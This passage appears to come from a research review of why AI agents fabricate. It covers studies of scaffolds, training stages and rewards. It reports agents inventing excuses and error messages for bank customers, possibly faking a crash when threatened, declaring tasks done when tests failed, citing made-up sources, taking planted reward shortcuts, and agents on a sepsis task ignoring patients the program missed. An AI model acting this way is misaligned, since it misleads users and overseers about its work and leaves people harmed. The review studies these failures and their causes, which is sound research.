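A developer can also write instructions that no reply satisfies. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, tested this at J.P. Morgan with GPT-4o as a bank employee. The agent had to help customers with their bills, but the scaffold blocked the step it needed to see a bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

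The researchers then closed off honest replies one at a time:

| Level | What the researchers added | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Threats of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, hints at excuses | None in 360 turns |
| 4 | Alerts for breaking rules, to stop the agent leaking data | None in 60 turns |
| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and a ban on dropping the role | 14 of 240 turns |
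| 7 | A ban on taking back earlier claims, and sample excuses | 71 of 240 turns |

The last two rows come from eight long sessions, four at each level, and the agent fabricated in six of them. At level 5 it told a customer that a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module was causing the delay, but its prompt described only a screen that was still loading. The zero at level 4 is too low, because the agent had already begun to cite "audit restrictions" that its prompt didn't mention.

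Agents fabricated less when their role gave them an honest way to decline a question. Of the five bank roles in the study, only the compliance officer didn't fabricate at level 5. That role's formal manner allowed replies such as "I am not authorised to comment". Sethi and colleagues also found that agents fabricate less when the prompt names a permitted way to report failure.

Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the agent the customer's real balance partway through a conversation. At level 5, the agent used the figure when given it at turn 5, before it had fabricated anything. At turn 10, after one fabricated reply, it acknowledged the figure but still claimed a system problem. At turns 15 and 20, it ignored the figure. The researchers suggest that fabrication reinforces itself, which is plausible, but they ran each condition only once. The conversation was also longer at the later turns,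 so length alone might explain the result.

They describe the fabrication as spontaneous, but the setup makes that hard to fully accept. The levels build on each other, so the agent at level 5 had already received hints at excuses and permission to give plausible explanations. At level 7, its simulated screen also showed pieces of error messages for it to complete. The researchers state that the customer's prompts never mentioned system errors, but in one sample line the customer asks whether the problem is "a 502 from the billing gateway". They tested only GPT-4o and didn't release their code or data.

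The incident that prompted the study is even harder to interpret. A user told a banking agent that its connection would end unless it handed over information, and three Python error messages followed. Rodríguez and colleagues think the agent faked a crash. The messages have the same format as real errors from tenacity, a Python package that retries failed calls, so the scaffold may have been displaying a genuine failure. But the memory addresses in them contain the letter "w", which real addresses never do. This suggests that the agent invented the messages, unless someone altered the transcript. No faked crash of this kind occurred in the controlled tests.

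### Teams in which nobody checks

Splitting a task among several agents also changes the scaffold, even if they all run on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers who couldn't message one another. Each team or single agent built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

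The agents could not meet both the sepsis detection goal and the cost goal, so they had to decide which to give up. Catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. With the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In a second task, a news recommender, the goal of limiting misinformation conflicted with the goal of attracting views.

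The table gives differences in safety score, in percentage points. All five models are Anthropic's.

| Model | Sepsis: single agent's advantage over the team | Sepsis: team's gain from a safety lead | News: single agent's advantage over the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 78.9 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 14.6 |
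| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, lost almost 60 points on one task and 3 on the other after the same change of scaffold. An operator couldn't have predicted either figure from how the model behaves alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A separate model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

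When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage on sepsis shrank from 24 points to 4. They note that this doesn't prove the behaviours caused the gap, because they only observed the behaviours and didn't assign them. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

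Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. The researchers point out that an agent that stays within its assigned part may just be following instructions well, as it was trained to. That is usually desirable, but it became dangerous here because the scaffold assigned no one to check the whole system.

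The study didn't measure false claims of success, but a team that never runs its finished program has no basis for reporting that it works.

### What a successful fix proves

If a failure disappears when only the scaffold changes, something about the old scaffold was necessary for it, at least with that model and those tasks. The model may have been equally necessary. In the reflection loop, changing either the prompt or the model largely removed the false belief about the task, so the success of one change is no evidence that the other factor played no part.

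A fix can also work without reversing the cause of a failure. On the sepsis task, Sonnet 4.6 lost less than a point by working in a team instead of alone, but adding a safety lead gained its team about 16 points. Most of that gain was therefore an improvement over the single agent rather than a recovery of what teamwork had lost.

Software can likewise block a model's error without correcting the model, as Wang and Sang found in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B had one tool, for testing code, but in 22 of 100 programming problems it tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A setting that allowed only valid tool calls eliminated all 22 errors and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. The weights hadn't changed, so the model could make the same error wherever the setting is off.

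If changing one part of a scaffold has no effect, the scaffold may still be the cause of the failure. Wang and Sang gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 200 tasks that each called for a tool. With the documented setup, the parser recognised no calls, although 166 of the responses contained one in a readable form. Replacing only the parser didn't help, and neither did replacing only the template that specifies the format of the model's calls. With both replaced, the parser recognised calls in 196 of the 200 responses. Someone who had tried only one replacement at a time would probably have concluded that the model couldn't call tools.

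## Crossing models with scaffolds

Replacing one part of an agent at a time can miss a failure that depends on two parts together. A crossed design avoids this by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Researchers can then calculate how much of the variation in results comes from the model, the scaffold and particular pairings of the two. So far they have mostly done this for task success, and in one large study for answers to safety questions, so the resulting percentages do not estimate how much fabrication is due to the scaffold.

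### Dividing up the variance

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, treat the average score from one run through a set of tasks as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + residual

The model effect is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus the overall average, and the scaffold effect is a scaffold's average across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects. The residual is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. With only one run per pair, researchers can't separate the interaction from chance. To calculate each term's share of the variation, they square its value for each run, add up the squares and divide by the sum of squares for all four terms.

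Here is an invented example with two models and two scaffolds. Each pair runs so many times that chance plays no part.

| Fabrication rate | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Average | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |

Each model's average differs from the overall average by 7.5 points, and so does each scaffold's. For model B in scaffold 2, adding the two effects to the overall average predicts 17.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 32.5%. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction is also 7.5 points, and it is the same size in the other three pairs. Model, scaffold and interaction therefore each account for a third of the variance, even though only one pair has a raised rate.

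Moving model B to scaffold 1 would prevent all of the extra fabrications, but moving model A would prevent none, so attributing a third of them to the scaffold doesn't mean that a better scaffold would prevent a third.

The shares also depend on which other models and scaffolds the experiment includes. Suppose the researchers add a third scaffold in which both models fabricate in 10% of runs. The faulty pair hasn't changed, but the model's share drops to 20%, and the scaffold and the interaction now account for 40% each.

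The shares also depend on whether they are calculated from the variance among pair averages or among individual runs. Each run either contains a fabrication or doesn't, and most of the variation in such yes-or-no results is between runs of the same pair. In the example with four pairs, the model, scaffold and interaction would each explain a third of the variance among pair averages but only 3.9% of the variance among individual runs.

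Even a well-measured model share still mixes ability with training.

### Five studies from 2026

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed public results of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and searching patient histories. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific fields.

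The other two studies found smaller percentages. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six leading models from February 2026 questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, both directly and through three scaffolds.

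| Study | Outcome | Main shares | Variance divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, well-connected runs only | Ability to solve coding tasks | Model 81%, scaffold 14%, pair 5% | Estimated ability of each agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores on medical tasks | Model 58%, scaffold 12%, interaction 12%, residual 18% | Average scores |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Success on science tasks | Reasoning ability 41.4%, scaffold 1.5% | The part their statistical model explains |
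| Zhang and colleagues | Success on customer service tasks | Scaffold 2.9%, model 0.8% | Individual runs |
| Gringras | Safe answers to test questions | Benchmark 15.1%, scaffold 0.5% | Individual answers |

Comparing the scaffold's 14% in one row with its 0.5% in another is misleading, if only because of the last column. On tau-bench, switching scaffolds changed one model's success rate by as much as 26.7 percentage points, even though the scaffold's figure there is only 2.9%. That change amounts to four of the 15 tasks, each tried once, so chance could account for much of it. Zhang and colleagues ask readers to conclude from these figures only that the scaffold ranked above the model.

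### When most models run in one scaffold

Bulut's 81% comes from a small part of the data. Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, a good result could be due to either. The statistical method still assigns each a share of the variance, but those shares then depend mostly on the method's built-in assumptions.

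Bulut therefore removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. The remaining 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds, gave the shares in the table. These shares are imprecise, and the interval for the scaffold's share, 2% to 39%, includes the 38% from the full data.

The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14% mainly because the estimated variance due to models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. The estimated variance due to scaffolds fell modestly, from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share among the 35 runs would have been about 30%.

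A second set of results, from the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, is better connected. In these results, the model accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the particular pairing of the two for 4%, with much narrower intervals.

The pair's share needs careful interpretation in both sets because it also includes chance and any unrecorded difference between runs, such as a newer version of the scaffold. Bad data can distort it too. Bulut dropped two SWE-bench runs with broken files, one of which marked every task as unsolved although the reported score was 69.6%. Keeping them would have raised the variance due to pairs more than fivefold.

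Adding more tasks can't make up for missing combinations. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks, many of which had results from only two or three scaffolds. On one set of programming contest problems, there were 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 pairs, so only one model had run in both. The researchers measured how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks, the reliability would be

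model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds or 0.91 with ten, however many tasks there are. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues examined, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

### Which models and scaffolds are in the test

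The choice of model accounts for a large share of the variation in scores when the models differ a lot. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 18 models in five scaffolds on everyday tasks. The best and worst models in the same scaffold were typically 47.9 percentage points apart, while the best and worst scaffolds for the same model were typically 8.3 points apart. Among only the five highest-scoring models, the gap between scaffolds was about the same, at 9.6 points, but the gap between models shrank to 7.9 points, so thescaffold mattered more than the model.

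*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that scaffolds can produce more variance than models on SWE-bench Verified. It tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they scored almost the same on a public leaderboard, so a small variance between models was to be expected. The medical study's result also depended on which models were included. On questions about long patient histories, switching scaffolds produced 0.64 times as much variance as switching models when all five models were included, and 1.45 times as much with only the three main ones.

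Similar scaffolds have the opposite effect. The two that Ríos-García and colleagues compared differ only in whether the model writes a tool call as ordinary text or as a structured object, so their 1.5% figure can't be generalized to scaffolds that differ in memory, stopping rules or error handling. The tool-call format can still matter a great deal if the parser is faulty, as it was for some of the models Gurram tested.

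### What a task score leaves out

In the medical study, scaffolds mostly affected whether the agent answered at all. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds using five models on each of two kinds of task. In eight of the ten comparisons, average scores on questions the agent answered in every scaffold differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. With the model Qwen3.6-35B, the ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

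A missing answer and an invented one can both score zero. A scaffold that gets its agents to answer more often could therefore raise both the average score and the number of fabrications, and the shares in the table would reflect only the higher score.

Some scoring rules can't detect fabrication. Zhang and colleagues examined their earlier benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's description of it. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

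The original scaffold also hid differences between models. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, leaving the model little to decide. On one task, seven models submitted identical data, so the choice of model explained none of the variance. When the researchers made the models do this work themselves and compared the submissions with the true records, scores ranged from 0 for Llama-3.3-70B to 1 for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-4o at 0.4.

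### Opposite effects that cancel out

The 0.5% of variance that Gringras attributes to scaffolds is an average over scaffolds and models that behaved very differently. Two of the three scaffolds, a ReAct loop and one in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point overall. The third, map-reduce, had the model split each question into parts, answer them in separate calls and combine the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, a serious drop equal to about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

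On the questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of safe answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. The average of the two changes is a gain of one point, which is far from either model's result. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in task success. Switching from the OpenClaw scaffold to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

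Part of the map-reduce effect probably comes from the test rather than the models' values. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options from the separate calls. In another experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without options, and scores changed by about 5 to 20 points on most of the safety tests.

The near-zero result for ReAct is also weak evidence about agents. The scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs with step records. The other runs were in effect a single answer under a different prompt. The only tools were a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad, so the model had few chances to invent a tool's result or to persist after an error.

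### The crossed studies closest to fabrication

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) comes closest to measuring false success. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Among other failures, they counted runs in which the agent declared the task done but the tests failed.

| Scaffold | Declared done, tests failed (Qwen, MiniMax) | Stopped without declaring success (Qwen, MiniMax) |
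|---|---|---|
| Goose | 0, 0 | 20, 15 |
| OpenCode | 0, 0 | 15, 16 |
| OpenHands | 6, 8 | 3, 1 |

If we divided up the variance in the six counts of false success, the scaffold would account for 97% of it. Vats and Golev conclude that Goose stops honestly when it is stuck, and that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success.

The counting rule makes this hard to accept, because a run counted as declared done only if the agent had made a "finish" call, whatever its last message said. If Goose and OpenCode normally end a run without such a call, an agent in either could write "all tests pass" and still be counted in the last column. This may have happened, given the large numbers in that column. The 97% could be mostly a difference in how scaffolds record the end of a run, and checking this would require reading the final messages.

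*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed models with four scaffolds and measured how often a run ended normally with something to grade. This measure has a similar problem, because it counts an agent that submits invented results on time as a success.

An agent that lacks information can ask for it instead of guessing. Huang and colleagues gave five models in four scaffolds tasks with vague or missing instructions, and recorded how often the agent asked for information or permission. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds. Request rates varied about twice as much between scaffolds as between models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points), but NullClaw accounted for nearly all of the variation between scaffolds. The study didn't count invented details, so it can't show whether agents that asked more also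 fabricated less.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured reward hacking, here meaning taking a planted shortcut that raises the score without doing the task properly. The researchers moved two models from their makers' own scaffolds to a shared one. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that scaffolds don't explain the difference between the models. But the gap shrank from about 20 points to 9, so scaffolds may well explain some of it.

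Ríos-García and colleagues make the broadest claim about behaviour. In 68% of the runs they examined, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it, which is close to unjustified persistence. They attribute such habits to the "base model", meaning the model inside the scaffold, although all three of their models had been post-trained. They analysed these habits only in ReAct runs, so the scaffold never varied. The 41.4% in the table doesn't support the claim either, because it measures how well reasoning ability, tested with separate questions, predicts task success.

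Other studies measure fabrication but don't cross models with scaffolds. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests with false premises, such as impossible claims about an algorithm's speed. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in whether a model hallucinated, and differences between models explained 15%. The study did not include the scaffold as a factor. Gurram's study of fabricated tool results used only one scaffold.

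Researchers could fill the gap by running each of Gurram's models several times in that scaffold and several times in one with a native tool interface. If fabrication disappeared in the second scaffold, the results would resemble the invented example above, and the percentages would depend on how many of the models fabricate in the first scaffold.

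## Comparing training stages and changing the training

Crossed experiments can't separate a model's ability from its training. Researchers can come closer to separating the two by following one model through its training stages, or by training copies of it under different rewards. Most of this work uses small open models because companies seldom release base versions of their best models.

### Invented citations at each stage

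In a November 2026 study of whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, Naboulsi tested how often models invent sources at each stage of training. The models had no tools, so they answered from memory. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third call for a well-known source, a third call for an obscure one that other works have cited between 2 and 49 times, and a third have no correct source.

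The obscure sources are meant to separate inability from incentive. A model probably hasn't memorised an obscure source, and it can't have memorised one that doesn't exist. If it fabricates only because it can't recall a source, it should do so about equally often for obscure and nonexistent sources. Naboulsi argues that a model trained towards fabrication should treat the two differently, because the honest answer is different for each. The specific prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure sources.

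That last step is doubtful, because a model that remembers nothing relevant may be unable to tell an obscure source from a non-existent one. If training rewarded it for made-up citations in one class, it would probably produce them in the other too.

Naboulsi tested three open models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each at four stages: the base model, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training, and the final release. A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation. A response without citations counted as honest.

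For obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the rise had appeared after fine-tuning on examples, when the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models. The odds reached about 17 times the base models' after preference training and stayed there in the final release.

The largest part of the rise came during fine-tuning on examples, when no grader scores the model's own attempts. A grader that rewards citations therefore can't have directly caused that part, though developers may have chosen examples full of citations. Such a grader could have contributed more directly to the smaller rise during preference training.

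The base models' low rate of fake citations isn't a sign of caution, because they rarely cited anything. Only 5 to 21% of their responses contained a citation, compared with 76 to 84% for the final models.

The prediction about obscure sources failed. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about the same factor for obscure sources as for well-known ones (ratio 1.09, interval 0.98 to 1.21). The test was weak because Naboulsi had run only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

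Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%. The ratio dropped to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the overall rise for obscure sources shrank to 36.7 percentage points (from 8.1% to 44.8%). The reasoning behind the prediction is doubtful, so its failure isn't strong evidence against the training explanation. Still, the comparison designed to isolate an incentive showed no sign of one.

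### What happens when users ask for sources

Changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed gave a clearer result. The post-trained models among the first twelve checkpoints fabricated in 34.2% of responses with a neutral prompt and in 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. The rate was 45.5% when the prompt asked for a long, thorough answer but didn't mention sources, so length explains only part of the increase.

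The rate for the three base models fell instead, from 9.0% to 0.8%, because they mostly stopped citing anything. But the rate for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added checkpoints, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as in a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The increase in post-trained models was almost the same with fifteen checkpoints, from 35.2% to 74.9%.

Asking a model for two citations doesn't reduce what it knows about the literature, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the jump. But the jump doesn't show that training rewarded fake citations. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that complies with a request for sources it can't look up will invent some, even if no grader rewarded invented ones. Naboulsi raises this instruction-following explanation and accepts that the study can't rule it out.

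Some of the other results also fit what an obedient model would do. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. Much of the effect of asking for sources also came from the number of citations. In Naboulsi's fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the request's effect on the odds of fabrication differed between base and post-trained models by a factor of 6.75, which fell to 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations.

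Naboulsi also built a crude automatic judge that scored responses on features such as the number and format of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the final model's response over the base model's in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6%, close to chance, when both responses had the same number of citations. A grader that doesn't check sources could therefore reward fabrication by rewarding more citations. However, Naboulsi had trained the judge on responses from other base and post-trained models, so it may simply have learned that post-trained models cite more. The result also doesn't show that any developer used such a grader.

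The exact rates are also uncertain, much more so than the direction of the effect. Naboulsi checked a sample by hand and found that about a fifth of the citations the study's main judge had called fabricated were real. In a more conservative analysis, asking for citations raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate from 31.7% to 57.2%.

### Training an agent to think before it acts

In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025, revised 2026), Yin, Sha and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, using artificial tasks that required tools. In one run, the model had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and in another it called tools directly. Both runs used the same data, reward rule and settings.

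The researchers then gave the models requests that needed a tool they didn't have. In one test the models had no tools, and in the other they had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to report that the necessary tool was missing. The last column of the table gives the average reward on the training tasks' validation set.

| Model | Failed with no tool | Failed with an irrelevant tool | Reward reached |
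|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase comes more from the reasoning step than from reinforcement learning in general. But the runs also differ in how much the models learned. Direct training raised the reward by 0.06, and training with reasoning raised it by 0.23. Training with reasoning added 55 percentage points of failures in the test without tools and 45 in the test with an irrelevant tool, compared with about 25 and 34 if failures had grown in proportion to the reward gained.

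By this rough calculation, the amount of learning could account for nearly half of the increase in one test and about three quarters in the other. The true relationship may not be a straight line, so these shares are only illustrative. A fairer comparison would use the reasoning model from the point in training when its reward had also reached 0.28. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so they could probably make that comparison without more training.

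In the test without tools, the judge marks a response as a hallucination if it calls the missing tool, answers the question directly or tries to write a replacement tool, so the 90.2% isn't a rate of invented results. Each request names the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", and the system prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant." The original model sometimes invented a result, such as a restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", but a model just trained on tool calls may only write a call to the tool that the user named. In the *AgentAM* test, a model without its tools usually stopped after writing a fake call and invented a result much less often.

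When Yin and colleagues trained the same original model only on school maths problems, which involve no tools, its failure rates also rose in both tests as its maths improved. A habit of calling tools therefore can't be the whole cause. Training with reasoning and tools didn't simply make the model worse at following instructions, either. Its scores on two tests of instruction-following fell by less than three points, and its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

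*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) explains the maths result differently. Training on maths problems gives zero reward for anything except the right number, so it never rewards a model for declining to answer. On this view, the model learns to always produce an answer, and does the same with requests it can't fulfil. This explanation again attributes the behaviour to training, with reasoning in a minor role.

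Ravikumar's reading can't explain the gap in the table by itself, because neither run gave credit for declining. It could explain the gap when combined with the difference in how much the models learned. Researchers could test it by repeating the maths training with some unanswerable problems and giving the model credit for saying they can't be answered. If failures then stopped rising while the model still reasoned at length, the missing credit would be the more likely cause.

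Yin and colleagues also tried to fix the reasoning model. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its failure rate when it had no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They describe this loss as unavoidable, but testing one retraining method on one small model isn't enough to show that.

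### Why reasoning helps in one test and hurts in another

These results seem to contradict those of Kaynar and colleagues, whose agents fabricated more when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning. But Kaynar and colleagues changed what trained models wrote during a run, while Yin and colleagues changed the training itself. Writing out its reasoning might help a model detect a problem even if the training that taught it to reason made it more likely to answer.

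That can't be the full explanation, because Yin and colleagues also compared finished models, including two Qwen3 models with a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights.

| Comparison | Failed with no tool | Failed with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 → its "Thinking" version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
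| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Most of these increases are small. For Qwen3-8B without tools, failures rose from 12 to 16 in 296 requests, which could easily be chance. But the same model's failure rate rose 20 points when it had an irrelevant tool, which is too large to dismiss, so reasoning during a run can do harm without any new training.

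Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. The agents in the tool-fault study had a result to examine while they reasoned, whereas the agent in the tests by Yin and colleagues has only a request and perhaps a calculator. Reasoning about how to fulfil the request can easily lead it to try something.

Differences in scoring add to the contrast. Yin and colleagues count a call to a missing or irrelevant tool as a failure on its own. In a full agent run, the scaffold would normally return an error for a call to a missing tool, and the agent could still report honestly that it had no suitable tool. Kaynar and colleagues judged only the final answer, so they would have counted a bad call followed by an honest report as honest.

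A crossed experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model to reason and another to act directly, run each with and without written reasoning, and test all four combinations on both kinds of task. Until then, it is too general to say either that reasoning makes agents fabricate or that it keeps them honest.

### Credit for saying "I don't know"

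If the incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues is right, models will guess less when training gives them credit for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored -1. The researchers varied only the reward for abstaining.

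If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining only when p is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward for abstaining. The table gives this break-even chance for each reward and each model's results after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen: correct, wrong, abstained |
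|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, even a random guess among the four answers does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Raising the reward to 0.3 cut Qwen's wrong answers from 39.3% to 10.3%. The starting model, the questions and the prompt were the same in both runs, so the reward caused the difference. Comparing released checkpoints can't provide this kind of evidence.

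The result also depended on the model's ability. Between those two settings, Qwen lost about a fifth of its correct answers and nearly three quarters of its wrong ones, so it could often tell which questions to skip. Granite, the weaker model, stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but these are large enough to be reliable.

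The training also made Qwen abstain more often as the confidence threshold set by the reward rose. In Moon's tests, small open models of about the same size barely responded when the threshold was given in the prompt instead.

The method failed on maths problems with open-ended answers, where Granite never abstained after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues blame a lack of exploration. Their training algorithm generates eight responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the maths problems, so only about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention to reinforce.

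Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples with 30% of the answers randomly replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong. They consider this a good trade compared with the original model, which got about half of its answers wrong. But the version with reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the version with the extra step had 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 31 points fewer correct ones. The two versions also had different rewards for abstaining, so the fine-tuning may not have caused all of the drop in correct answers.

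The same algorithm can get stuck at the other extreme. If all eight responses to a question are "I don't know", they all score the same, so none is above average and the algorithm gets no signal for changing the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of such collapses and describes them as a practical caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The paper favours training models on correct answers and on the accuracy of their stated confidence, instead of offering abstention as a separate action with its own reward.

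Agents that use search tools have also collapsed in this way. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning to refuse 99.9% of questions. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search well will get few answers right, so refusing can earn it more reward on average than trying to answer. Fine-tuning on examples, by contrast, had too little effect. When 10 to 30% of the examples were refusals, agents refused only 11 to 13% of questions, and accuracy fell slightly, from 53% to between 50.5 and 52.5%.

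A developer can therefore train a model to fabricate less by changing the reward. However, the right reward setting depends on the model and the task, and a poor choice can produce an agent that does nothing.

### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes more exactly how ability and reward combine. It trains models on logic tasks and varies the ratio r/b between two payoffs. Honesty broke down when this ratio was below about 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before reinforcement learning.

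One would expect this if a genuine attempt gets reward r only when it succeeds, with probability p, and a bluff always gets reward b. The genuine attempt then has the higher average reward only if p × r is greater than b. For a model that succeeds 77% of the time, r would need to be at least 1.30 times b. When the researchers raised that model's success rate to 86%, the predicted threshold fell to 1.16. With the same rewards, at a ratio of 1.2, the weaker version should learn to bluff and the stronger one should keep making genuine attempts.

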